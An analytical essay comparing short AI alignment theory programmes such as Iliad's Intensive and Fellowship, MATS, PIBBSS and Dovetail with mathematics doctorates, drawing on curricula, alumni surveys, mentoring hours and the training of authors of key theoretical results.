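Short programmes let people try alignment theory without committing years to it. A taught intensive is like a compressed graduate course, with lectures and exercises. In a mentored fellowship, each trainee works on a research problem with an experienced researcher. "Residency" can mean several things, but in the one that Iliad and PIBBSS ran in early 2026, people who could already do research had six weeks to write a proposal for outside funders.

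### Iliad's residency, Fellowship and Intensive

Iliad is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. It runs a conference series, is setting up an alignment journal, and selects trainees mainly for their mathematics. Its partner in the residency is PIBBSS, a nonprofit that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety and has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt).

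The residency took place in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026. PIBBSS (2025) described a competitive applicant as a doctoral or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, or someone with equivalent research experience. Residents received $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, and worked with a mentor who had connected deep mathematics with machine learning experiments. They were to finish with a detailed research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders such as Open Philanthropy and UK AISI in the hope of 6 to 24 months of support.

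The call listed 35 possible topics and marked 20 as more developed. Most of these 20 concern learning and neural networks, including training dynamics and computational mechanics. The less developed topics include embedded agency, rational preferences and how an agent can trust its successors. A resident in agent foundations might therefore have had to spend much of the six weeks defining the problem.

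Iliad then replaced the residency with two programmes, a month-long Intensive and a three-month Fellowship. Iliad said in its announcement that three months gives fellows enough time to produce substantial research, which suggests that the six-week residency had been too short. The first Fellowship was due to run from June to August 2026, in collaboration with PrincInt. Iliad wanted people likely to have or be working towards a doctorate in a mathematical subject, but did not require one. People who do very well in the Intensive can go on to the Fellowship.

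The Intensive is much easier to get into. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* reports 40 applicants for April 2026 and a cohort of 16. One person asked whether undergraduate calculus and probability, plus some self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would be enough. Iliad replied that it probably would have been in April, but that the standard could change. Students get weekday lunches and dinners, and $5,000 towards travel and housing.

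Participants study from ten until six, five days a week, for four weeks. Iliad counts about 6.5 hours of learning a day, or 130 hours in total. This is roughly the class time of three semester-long graduate courses, but the 130 hours also include reading and exercises.

### What the Intensive teaches

Iliad (2026) published the course materials, which about 20 people helped develop. The materials contain 19 modules, each meant to take a day, and a list of prerequisites.

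| Part of the course | Days | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | The alignment problem; how companies align models; learning goals from human behaviour |
| Learning | 5 | Principles of learning; puzzles of deep learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; tracing behaviour to training data |
| Abstractions and interpretability | 4 | Machine-learning engineering; mechanistic interpretability; computational mechanics; natural abstractions |
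| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning; idealised agents; agent foundations; world models |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | Debate; hidden messages and backdoors; worst-case interpretability |

A day is long enough to introduce an idea precisely. In the singular learning theory module, for example, students learn to define the learning coefficient λ by measuring volume. If a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its error is *x*² + *y*², the settings with error below ε fill a disc of area πε, which shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ is 1. If the error is just *x*², these settings fill a strip whose area shrinks only in proportion to √ε, so λ is ½ and the model behaves like a simpler one, even though it still has two parameters.

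The debate module includes a proof that an ideal debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The debaters keep halving their disagreement. If they disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps, one states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. If the final answer is false, one of the halves must contain a mistake, and the opponent says which. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

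The agent foundations module has six topics, so each gets about an hour. One is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An agent reasoning in such a system therefore cannot show in general that a successor with the same axioms will reach only true conclusions. Students also spend part of a day on AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and prove that its predictions converge to the truth for the actions it takes. The proof doesn't cover actions it avoids, which is why a bad prior can still keep it from ever trying better ones.

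The course covers ARC's heuristic arguments only at the end of the module on worst-case interpretability, and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has no module of its own. Four days cover engineering, reinforcement learning, mechanistic interpretability and current industry practice, which a theorist needs to know about but which involve less new mathematics.

According to Iliad, the April students mostly liked the course and recommended it, but the teaching was uneven and some doubted the choice of topics. Iliad selected the testimonials it published, so they are weak evidence.

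One commenter also objected to the materials' account of coherence arguments. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to swap each option for the one they prefer, and end up back where they started with less money. According to the materials, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximising a utility function. The commenter had written a post disputing this and was surprised that the materials did not mention it. The usual counterexample is an agent with gaps in its preferences, which cannot rank, say, a job in Paris against one in Rome. It can still avoid being exploited if it remembers what it has turned down and never accepts anything worse. An introduction to agent foundations may therefore teach students something that specialists dispute, which is not usually a concern in an introductory algebra course.

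### Iliad's later cohorts

Iliad has expanded quickly. Iliad's announcement of its autumn programmes (2026) lists four cohorts to follow the April and June Intensives: a three-week one in Berkeley in August, and four-week ones in September, October and November, alternating between London and Berkeley. If each of the six cohorts has 16 to 30 students, Iliad will have taught 96 to 180 people in 2026. It selects students on "estimated mathematical strength" and cannot offer them visas.

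The autumn Fellowship runs from 7 September to 4 December and provides $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad (2026) then added an 11-week cohort starting in October and 14-week cohorts starting in November and December, because it thinks very capable AI may arrive soon. Applications for the December cohort close on 19 October.

Four Fellowship cohorts are therefore due to overlap in the first week of December. Iliad can rent more desks fairly easily, but good mentors are harder to find. A mentor who takes two extra fellows that week will have less time for the others.

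### MATS

MATS is much larger than Iliad and does mostly experimental research. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows receive $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026), though many theorists will hardly need the computing money. Applicants first choose broad tracks, including theory, and those who advance choose streams led by particular mentors.

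For the theory track, MATS looks for applicants who have shown they can do hard formal work, ideally in writing. Strong candidates have come from formal philosophy and economic theory as well as mathematics, physics and computer science. Fellows should produce a paper, report or formal result by the end of the programme, but MATS expects many to continue refining it afterwards, because theory usually takes longer than experiments.

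MATS's *Program Overview* describes one or two hours a week with a mentor and more frequent written messages. Over ten weeks, that comes to 10 to 20 hours, at least as much time as Critch guessed a new graduate student might need from someone in the field. Fellows write a research plan after about a month and present their work at the end.

After the main programme, MATS (2026) offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month and says that over 80 per cent of fellows receive one. MATS's *Autumn 2026* instead gives the figure as roughly 80 per cent of those who applied, which would be a smaller share of all fellows if some didn't apply. The extension matters a great deal for theory because a fellow who gets the full year has more than 14 months in total, enough to abandon a bad approach and try another.

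MATS (2026) is also launching a Residency of 6 to 24 months, with applications open until 31 October 2026. It supports the research itself, whereas the PIBBSS residency only helps people apply for funding elsewhere.

Theorists have usually been a minority at MATS. Its mentors in the winter of 2023–24 included Kosoy, Murfet, Hoogland and Oesterheld, but MATS reports that 52 per cent of final presentations featured interpretability. Scholars rated their own improvement that winter at 1.5 points out of 10 for technical depth, 1.9 for breadth and 1.4 for research taste. Although these are self-assessments, the order is believable because newcomers can learn what others are working on much faster than they can learn to choose a good problem.

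### PrincInt and Dovetail

PrincInt still runs the PIBBSS Fellowship, which pairs researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with AI safety mentors for three months. The summer 2026 fellowship offered $4,000 a month plus housing support. PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions in the mathematical foundations of AI, held jointly with the Fields Institute in Toronto. A mathematician who has just finished a doctorate may find these positions more useful than another three-month fellowship.

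PrincInt's *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026) announces another cohort, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It says past fellows have gone to Anthropic, UK AISI, Oxford and Harvard, among other places, but doesn't say how many went to each or what the rest are doing.

Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, offered a ten-week fellowship in 2026, funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The work was purely mathematical and mostly concerned what it means for an agent to have a model of the world. The fellowship paid £30 an hour, or £12,000 for ten full-time weeks, and fellows could work half-time if they had other commitments (Dovetail, 2026). Fellows had to live in the UK and have the right to work there.

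Dovetail was open to anyone ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Applicants had a 20-minute interview and then a longer one about possible projects. Those who got further received £200 to spend six to ten hours writing a proposal. The proposal seems a good way to select theorists, because it tests whether someone can turn a vague question into a mathematical one.

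Dovetail planned a group of about four to six people besides its two leaders, meeting two to five times a week, so its fellows could expect more contact with their mentors than a typical MATS fellow. Even so, Dovetail estimates that people need about six weeks to see how the concepts of agent foundations relate to its research problems, which leaves four weeks of a ten-week fellowship. It says that big results seem to take longer, and asks only for a write-up of some kind. It could extend fellowships with more funding.

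### What MATS alumni report

MATS has published the most about what its alumni do next. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Only 20 per cent of respondents had a PhD.

MATS (2024) found that 49 per cent of the MATS participants surveyed were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Since joining MATS, 54 per cent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64 per cent of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

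Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research, most commonly a post on the forum LessWrong. Seventy-eight per cent said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten per cent thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8 per cent thought it had made one much better.

Eighty-two per cent of MATS alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. Mentors with very little time tended to be less useful.

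A few alumni described harm. One had slightly damaged their relationship with their PhD supervisor by taking time away to work on something unrelated, and another came away feeling they had no place in AI safety. One had been applying for jobs in the field for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another was pausing a doctorate to join Anthropic. That may have been a good decision for them, but it is also one way a short programme can reduce the number of people who finish doctorates.

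More recently, MATS has claimed that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. It doesn't explain how it calculated these figures. In 2024 it was tracing where each former scholar worked, mostly from public information. If the newer figures come from that work, they don't depend on alumni answering a survey.

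### The 2025 survey and its unsigned analysis

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. The results appear in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses of MATS's internal data. It has no named author and is not on MATS's website. Notes in the text, such as "Saved to project memory", suggest that an AI system did at least part of the work.

There are good reasons to distrust the employment figures in *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), which covers 106 respondents and breaks them down by cohort. Combining the cohorts gives about 95 per cent at AI safety organisations and 81 per cent at frontier laboratories, the companies building the most advanced AI, so at least 76 per cent would have to be at both. This is hard to believe unless the analysis counts nearly every safety team at a laboratory as a separate organisation, and it is more likely that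 somebody coded the answers wrongly. The accompanying text gives a different range for safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more.

In the table, alumni mentioned skills most often (32 times), ahead of CVs (30) and professional connections (24). But according to the text, they credited connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills.

The publication figures are more plausible. About 68 of the 106 respondents had published something since MATS, and about 35 had a paper at a top conference. Among people from the eighth programme, held in summer 2025, only 12 of 33 had published, compared with 56 of 73 from earlier programmes. Most of the eighth cohort had had little time to publish, and some may still have been fellows when they answered.

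Neither survey gives separate results for theorists. This is a serious gap, because a programme could prepare people very well for experimental jobs while doing little for the few who want to prove theorems. No retrospective with outcome figures has turned up for Iliad, PIBBSS or Dovetail either, so it is unclear how many residents in the 2026 pilot won the funding they were supposed to apply for, although this would be easy to report.

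### Why these figures can't show what the training caused

Not everyone answers a voluntary survey, and people who have left a field are probably less likely to answer questions about it. MATS's first four programmes must have had about 157 alumni, of whom 72 replied. About 56 of those were doing alignment work, which gives the published figure of 78 per cent. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the other 85 were doing alignment work, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

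Even complete records would not remove the selection effect. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS admitted 15 per cent of its 429 applicants, and many mentors set applicants difficult problems before choosing among them. People who pass such a test are likely to do well wherever they go. When MATS asked that cohort what they would most likely have done instead, more than a third said alignment research (24 per cent independently, without a mentor, and 13 per cent with one).

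Alumni also have to guess what MATS did for them. MATS counts those who say a paper "possibly" would not have happened without the programme together with those who say "probably", although "possibly" is not a strong claim. People who enjoyed a programme, made friends there and got a job afterwards may well overestimate its influence, while others may underestimate it because they have forgotten how little they knew when they arrived.

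The surveys' main weakness is that they have no comparison group. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up working on alignment. If 65 of them would have done so anyway, the programme added 15 people, and if only 20 would have, it added 60, but its alumni survey would look the same in both cases.

Mentors' assessments don't establish how much a programme helped its scholars. MATS mentors thought that 77 per cent of the 56 scholars they evaluated in 2023–24 could produce a first-author paper at a top conference. They may have been right, since seven of the ten scholars from that cohort in the 2025 analysis reported having a paper at one. But most of the cohort's 63 scholars are missing from the analysis, and nobody asked what the rejected applicants had published.

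### A study that could

MATS could learn much more by following both the applicants who just got in and those who just missed a place. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. Waldinger's study of German mathematicians is similar in that something other than the students' ability determined who got the better training.

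Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off can show a programme's effect only if passing the cut-off changes their chance of getting a place. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS used an AI system to score applicants and passed those with the best scores to mentors. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026), another of the unsigned analyses, reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring experimental applicants who had got through in the normal way. Passing the cut-off therefore made almost no difference to people near it, since they weren't going to get a place anyway.

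The better cutoff to study is the one between the last person a mentor accepts and the first on the waiting list. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied that summer, 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. In the theory track, 687 people applied, mentors ranked 75, and 36 of those 75 received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 36 may have received offers from experimental streams. These simple counts are less likely to be wrong than the employment figures, but MATS should check them before anyone designs a study around them.

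Some people decline their offers, and others get in from the waiting list. The study should therefore compare everyone who received a first-round offer with everyone on the waiting list, and then adjust for attendance. Suppose that 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second attend, and that three years later 42 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second are doing alignment theory. A first-round offer raised the chance of attending by 60 percentage points and the chance of doing alignment theory by 12, so attending raised the chance of doing alignment theory by about 12/0.6 = 20 points.

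One cohort would be too small. With 36 people in one group and 39 in the other, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Five cohorts of the same size would reduce the standard error to about five points. MATS now runs three programmes a year, so this would take less than two years of admissions, plus follow-up time. MATS could start sooner by using past cohorts, if it kept the mentors' rankings.

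Mentors presumably put the better applicants first, so even applicants close to the cutoff may differ a little. A lottery would fix this. Each mentor could name the applicants they definitely want, then a few they consider about equally good, and MATS could draw lots for the remaining places. Mentors might dislike this, but some of these decisions are already close to arbitrary. In the unsigned analysis, what MATS knew from the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

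Measuring outcomes takes as much care as designing the comparison. Evaluators could find most people's jobs and publications online instead of relying on a survey. For theorists, they could also ask specialists to read each person's best work without knowing who had attended a programme, and to judge separately whether the mathematics is correct and whether the result matters for alignment. Counting publications would not separate these two qualities, and would favour experimentalists, who usually publish faster.

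Many rejected applicants will go to Iliad, start a doctorate or find another mentor. The study would therefore measure what MATS adds compared with applicants' real alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know. Iliad could run a similar study of its Intensives, since it selects every cohort on mathematical strength and uses a common application form. Its April cohort alone was far too small, but six cohorts a year might be enough.

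Such a study would provide little evidence about the very best applicants, because they are never close to the admission cutoff. MATS believes that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional people. If so, a programme could make little difference to the typical borderline applicant and still be worth its cost because of what it does for two or three others.

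## Whether short programmes can replace a doctorate in mathematics-heavy work

A short programme is a substitute for a doctorate if someone without doctoral training finishes it with the same ability as a doctoral graduate, and a complement if it adds something to a doctorate that the person has already begun or finished.

A short programme can add a lot to a doctorate without being a good replacement for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong mathematics graduate has a 1 per cent chance of proving something useful for alignment in the next few years. A fellowship alone raises the chance to 3 per cent, a doctorate alone raises it to 5 per cent, and the two together raise it to 25 per cent. The fellowship then adds 20 percentage points for people with a doctorate and 2 for people without one. If it mostly admitted people with doctorates, its alumni would do very well, but their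 success would not be a good reason for an undergraduate to skip the doctorate.

### Gleave's case for the doctorate

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued in 2024 that people in AI safety undervalue doctorates. Their post mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who enjoyed his own doctorate at Berkeley. He recommends a doctorate for future research leads but not for most other jobs. By research leads he means people who come up with research ideas, choose among them and decide what to do about the results.

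Gleave's first premise is that students need frequent feedback from experienced researchers. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good mentor can often tell immediately whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets about 26 assessments in the time it would take to test one idea. Students also hear the reasons for each assessment, and Gleave advises them to learn to predict the judgement of other professors, postdocs and senior students as well as their advisor's. Students who start to disagree with their advisor are on their way to becoming research leads.

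The second premise is that doctoral students are free to try things. They can more or less count on funding and a moderately supportive environment for three to five years, which Gleave considers long enough for two or more ambitious agendas. Their advisors also have a reason to help, because other academics judge advisors by how well their students do.

Gleave's third premise is that the alternatives provide weak mentoring or little practice in choosing problems. Independent researchers usually work alone. He thinks that most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. Research engineers and assistants quickly learn to carry out projects, but someone else usually chooses them. Many alignment nonprofits also have fixed agendas and fairly junior staff.

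Gleave's list of alternatives doesn't include mentored fellowships. So even if all three premises are true, they show only that a doctorate is better than working alone or taking an engineering job, not that it is better than a good fellowship.

In the comments, one reader doubted that mentors' time was so scarce, since MATS kept finding new mentors who were happy to give 30 minutes a week. Another replied that MATS mentoring is short and that good research taste probably takes years to develop. The first reader said that MATS was not a replacement for a doctorate, but thought many mentors might gladly continue with their mentees afterwards. Nobody in the discussion knew how often this happens. It would be useful to know, because mentoring that continued for three years would be much closer to a doctorate than the programme's length suggests.

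### The replies

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, gives a much bleaker account of the feedback doctoral students get. They often work alone and may see their supervisor once a week. The supervisor may have too many students on too many topics to be an expert in any one student's area. A project can take months or years, and the student finds out only after finishing it whether a conference will accept the paper or anyone will use the result.

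Gleave would be content with a weekly meeting, so the disagreement is about how useful the typical supervisor is. He assumes the supervisor is a leading researcher who takes an interest, but concedes that mentoring varies a lot in quality. He thinks a job at a good nonprofit probably beats a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

Another objection, from a commenter under Gleave's post, is that many doctorates teach poor methods, deliberately obscure writing and possessiveness about ideas, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thinks almost any other job is better preparation than a doctorate with a bad advisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisors but rejected the conclusion. Most people he had seen study under flawed advisors became fine researchers, partly because they also learned from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review. He added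 that a doctorate drills students in simple precautions, such as comparing a method with a baseline and repeating a run with different random seeds. He often finds these missing from safety research by people who have had neither a doctorate nor a close mentor.

A third commenter, who has a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, agreed that doctoral students learn to develop and evaluate research programmes, but guessed that they spend less than 1 per cent of their time on it.

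The critics partly agree with Gleave about freedom. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* accepts that students build taste by having ideas, watching them fail and having more, but says that some supervisors micromanage and that even tolerant ones are unlikely to support an idea they hate. Friends of Critch made a similar argument, that it was better to learn through deliberate practice than inside an institution. He replied in *Deliberate Grad School* that a self-driven student can use a doctorate to acquire skills and connections deliberately.

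The critics' strongest argument is that there are good alternatives to a doctorate, at least for experimental work. Several commenters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates and give them some research mentoring. One person without a first degree had published machine-learning papers with little guidance before joining OpenAI, though they warned that their case was unusual. Anthropic's fellowship doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or machine-learning experience, and more than 35 per cent of past fellows have joined the company full time. Many of them would have done well without the fellowship, but a doctorate clearly isn't necessary for this kind of work.

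*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also gives an argument for doctorates that Gleave leaves out. A student who cares about AI safety may take a university place that would otherwise have gone to somebody with no interest in it, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher instead. A place on an alignment fellowship would likewise have gone to someone else interested in safety. One commenter there points out that doctoral students can attend fellowships and training events during their degree, so nobody has to choose permanently between the two.

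### What changes for theory

Both sides mostly discuss experimental work. Gleave's precautions are for people who train models, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* complains that academics lack computing power and access to the best models. These shortages matter little to someone proving theorems, as the essay's author acknowledges in a reply to a commenter.

Feedback in theoretical work can be very fast. A student who conjectures that a debate judge can detect any contradiction by checking claims two at a time can refute the conjecture within a minute, using the claims "A is true", "B is true" and "A and B are not both true". Any two of these are consistent, but the three together are not. If a conjecture passes such tests, however, the student may work on it for a year with no sign of whether a proof is close. Gleave and colleagues say that lacking a mentor is a greater disadvantage in fields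 without quick empirical feedback, which makes their first premise stronger for theory than for most of the work they had in mind.

Research engineers can learn engineering on the job by doing work that a company needs every day. Hardly any employer has daily work that would teach a beginner functional analysis, so aspiring theorists have few paid ways to learn it outside a university. They also need to learn to state every assumption and to check that a definition doesn't include cases it was meant to exclude. Most people learn these habits from teachers and classmates who repeatedly find gaps in their proofs.

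But a doctorate does less to improve a theorist's judgement about alignment. Gleave concedes that it will teach students to predict whether a project will work, but will do very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety unless people around them care about that question. An experimenter who studies current language models can compare the theory of why they are dangerous with a real system. A theorist can spend four years on elegant problems that no longer have much to do with any real system.

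*notes (from a very jr researcher) on alignment training pipeline* argues that people can learn mathematics, computer science and philosophy at university or on their own, but have to get their understanding of the alignment problem from the alignment community. A senior researcher had told the writer that only one-to-one time with a mentor can pass on this understanding, and that exercises among beginners can't. This troubled the writer because it makes mentors' time the bottleneck. The evidence is one conversation, but this division between technical training and mentorship seems about right for theory, and it means short programmes complement a doctorate rather than replace it.

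### Whom the programmes admit

The programmes' entry requirements support the same conclusion. Kosoy described her typical applicant for the summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship as a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, though she required no official credentials. She wanted people who had already proved original theorems, as she had in her 2024 call for MATS applicants, and said a strong candidate would have at least one publication, preprint or comparable piece of work.

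Kosoy's fellows choose a project from a list. They typically explain an existing idea from the learning-theoretic agenda in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps with proofs of some basic results. That is a sensible first project for a capable mathematician who is new to the agenda. It would be a strange way to teach someone to prove theorems for the first time, and Kosoy doesn't claim that it would do so.

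Like Iliad's Fellowship, Kosoy's programme doesn't require a formal qualification but still expects the same level of mathematics. This is fair to people who taught themselves, as Kosoy largely did, but her programme doesn't replace the training that most successful applicants already have.

Taught courses admit people earlier. A six-week online course in learning theory, at four hours a week, was open to anyone with the mathematical proficiency of a university mathematics major, with or without a degree. According to its *Announcement*, it was the first part of a longer syllabus that starts with classical questions, such as how many examples a learner needs, and eventually reaches infra-Bayesianism. Twenty-four hours is enough for a useful introduction, but mastering the agenda probably takes something closer to the lecturer's own training, which was a mathematics doctorate from Stanford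 followed by two years of work with Kosoy.

Critch's advice in *From Math Grad School to AI Alignment* also assumes that readers already know the mathematics they need. Most of the people asking him for guidance were doctoral students in mathematics at top universities. He suggested that such students read an article and a book on the risks of AI, then 3 to 10 technical papers from CHAI's bibliography. After that, they should either publish at a leading AI conference or write up their own mathematical ideas for controlling a superintelligent system. If their work impressed an alignment group, they could ask to visit. None of these steps involves learning more mathematics, though a student from an unsuitable branch might well need to.

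More academics may move into alignment. *AI Chased Me from Academia* is by a physicist who left a dream job among some of the world's best physicists to work on alignment, and who made plenty of mistakes while learning the skills to switch. The physicist thinks thousands of academics, especially mathematicians, were also shocked by AI this summer. If even a few hundred of them apply to short programmes, the programmes will have less reason to take a chance on beginners.

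### Counting the hours

Meeting for an hour a week adds up to 12 hours with a mentor over a 12-week fellowship, and 200 hours with a supervisor over a five-year doctorate with 40 weeks of meetings a year. The table compares these totals with those for a ten-week MATS fellowship, in which mentors give one or two hours a week, and for the same fellowship followed by a 12-month extension. The figures are based on a 40-hour week, about 60 working weeks for the extended fellowship and no change in how often the mentor and fellow meet.

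| Training | Hours with the mentor or supervisor | Trainee's own working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-week MATS fellowship | 10–20 | 400 |
| 12-week fellowship | 12 | 480 |
| MATS fellowship with a year's extension | 60–120 | 2,400 |
| Five-year doctorate | 200 | 8,000 |

Iliad's 14-week cohorts make little difference. Fellows may take two of those weeks off at the end of the year, so one hour a week would total 12 to 14 hours.

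Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week comes to six hours over 12 weeks and 100 hours over five years. Critch's guess at the guidance a strong student needs also happens to be 100 hours, ten from someone in alignment and 90 from experts in other fields. On these figures, a 12-week fellowship and a doctorate with an ordinary mathematician complement each other almost exactly. The fellowship provides the ten hours but little of the other 90, while the doctorate provides twice the 90 but may include no guidance from anyone in alignment.

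The value of an hour of mentoring also varies. If four fellows share an hour-long weekly call, each gets about 15 minutes of the mentor's attention, or three hours over 12 weeks. In a doctorate, the later hours are probably more useful than the early ones, because by then the supervisor knows which mistakes the student tends to make.

The difference in how many hours the trainees themselves work seems more important. A doctoral student works about 17 times as long as a 12-week fellow, though American students may spend up to 600 hours a year teaching. Much of the remaining time goes on courses, exercises and failed proofs, and even a very clever trainee has no obvious way to get through these 17 times faster.

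The extra time in a doctorate also makes it easier to attempt risky problems. A fellow who gets stuck for a month loses about a third of the fellowship, while a doctoral student loses less than 2 per cent of the degree. Fellows therefore have good reason to choose problems that are certain to produce a write-up, but this is poor practice for learning which hard problems are worth the risk.

However, the neuroscientist's guess supports the case for short programmes. One per cent of 8,000 hours is 80 hours, which a 12-week fellow could match by spending a sixth of the fellowship on deciding what to work on and why. If the guess is roughly right for mathematics, a fellowship could offer as much practice in choosing problems as a doctorate does. But it couldn't show the fellow how those choices turned out, because that may take years to become clear.

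### Who had a doctorate when

The next table covers five of the best-known theoretical results from across the agendas and gives each author's training when the work came out, so far as public biographies show it. For the local learning coefficient and prover–estimator debate, it counts only the people credited on the first version. The ARC paper is about when a defender can tell that an input is activating a backdoor hidden in a program.

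| Result | Had a doctorate | In doctoral training | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction (2016) | Garrabrant, Critch | Benson-Tilsen | Soares, Taylor |
| Infra-Bayesianism (2020) | – | – | Kosoy, Appel |
| Local learning coefficient (2023) | Murfet, Wei | Lau | – |
| ARC's paper on backdoor defence (2024) | Christiano, Hilton | Lecomte | Xu |
| Prover–estimator debate (2025) | Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras | – | – |

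The five results have 17 authors, of whom nine had doctorates, three were working towards one and five had none. Critch, who is fairly typical of the nine with doctorates, studied algebraic geometry as a doctoral student from 2008 to 2013 and held a research fellowship from 2015 to 2017. Logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of reasoners who don't know everything their beliefs imply, appeared during that fellowship.

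Four of the five people without doctorates worked on agent foundations or the learning-theoretic agenda. Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google who taught himself from textbooks, attended a workshop at MIRI and joined its staff in 2014. Jessica Taylor joined MIRI in 2015 with a master's degree in computer science. Kosoy had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and had worked in the software industry for years. Other well-known theorists also lack doctorates. Yudkowsky has no degree, and John Wentworth, who studies how different minds might arrive at the same concepts, has only a bachelor's degree.

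These people show that a theorist can do without the degree, but they are weaker evidence that three months of training can replace it. Soares's workshop was a short programme of a kind, though by the time logical induction came out he had spent about two years in a full-time research job alongside mathematicians. For him and for Taylor, the job provided much of the training that other people get from a doctorate.

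### Selection effects on both sides

The table lists only people who succeeded, and nobody knows how many tried, so it can't show whether doctoral training improves the chance of success. If 600 people with doctoral training and 1,000 without it had seriously tried alignment theory, the 12 successes in the first group would be 2 per cent and the five in the second would be 0.5 per cent, so doctoral training would look very useful. If only 100 people without it had tried, their success rate would be 5 per cent, and doctoral training would look like a disadvantage.

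Selection would still complicate the comparison, because universities choose people who are already good at mathematics. In *Interested in AI Alignment?*, Critch declined to help people get into Berkeley because he was "counting on the standard admissions process" to find the most promising researchers. If those students went on to do well, some of the credit belonged to the admissions committee. Gleave similarly conceded that, for students with flawed advisors, selection at admission might explain much of their success.

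Selection makes the evidence for short programmes even harder to interpret. When Kosoy takes a fellow who has already proved original theorems and the fellow then proves another, the fellowship may have supplied a good problem, but the fellow had learned to prove theorems before arriving. The self-taught theorists, such as Kosoy, are also an extreme case of selection. She would probably have done well in a doctorate, so her career is weak evidence of what a fellowship could do for a typical mathematics graduate.

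Waldinger's study at least separates the effect of a mathematics department from the ability of its students, but no study yet does this for short programmes. Iliad could provide a first indication by following anyone who joined its April 2026 Intensive with little more than undergraduate mathematics. In two or three years, it could report which of them have proved anything new and whether they have started a doctorate.

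### The answer for each agenda

In the complexity theory of debate, a short programme can't replace a doctorate. A good undergraduate can follow the proof that an ideal debate settles any question in PSPACE, but the prover–estimator paper's three original authors all had doctorates and still missed the mistake that Chen, Li and Xun found. Even as a complement to a doctorate, a fellowship may be unnecessary for a complexity theorist, because UK AISI can state many of the open problems in terms the theorist already understands. ARC's work on heuristic explanation uses a wider mix of mathematics and has more room for people without doctoral training, such as Mark Xu, but most of his co-authors on the backdoor paper had it.

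Only some work in singular learning theory needs a doctorate. Researchers can estimate a network's local learning coefficient with existing software, and a mathematics or physics graduate could learn to do this usefully during a fellowship. Proving new theorems about the coefficient is much harder.

For a model with two parameters and error (*x*² − *y*³)², the best settings form a curve with a sharp point at the origin. Near that point, the error stays below about ε when *x* is no bigger than ε^(1/4) and *y* no bigger than ε^(1/6). That gives an area of order ε^(5/12), so the exponent λ is 5/12. A student could learn this method in an afternoon. But the best settings of a real network lie in a space of thousands or millions of dimensions, usually with no such obvious scaling. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe needed a research paper to find λ for networks with just two linear layers. Someone who wants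 to prove results of this kind should do a doctorate. A master's thesis like Carroll's or Farrugia-Roberts's is a reasonable way to find out whether they want to.

The learning-theoretic agenda is unusual because the two people who developed infra-Bayesianism had no doctorates, yet one of them, Kosoy, now expects her trainees to have roughly doctoral ability. Kosoy spent years learning the mathematics, and she can't teach it to a fellow in three months while also explaining her own theory. For almost everyone, a fellowship with her therefore complements a doctorate rather than replacing it. She has said that CORAL might offer exceptional fellows a further paid fellowship if it has the money. Two or three years of that could substitute for a doctorate, but CORAL has struggled to pay for even one more researcher.

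Agent foundations is where a short programme has the best chance of replacing a doctorate. Some of its mathematics is elementary once somebody has found the right definition, and a supervisor in another field may not help much in finding it. Dovetail, which doesn't require a doctorate, could reasonably expect a talented undergraduate who knows graduate-level mathematics to contribute something.

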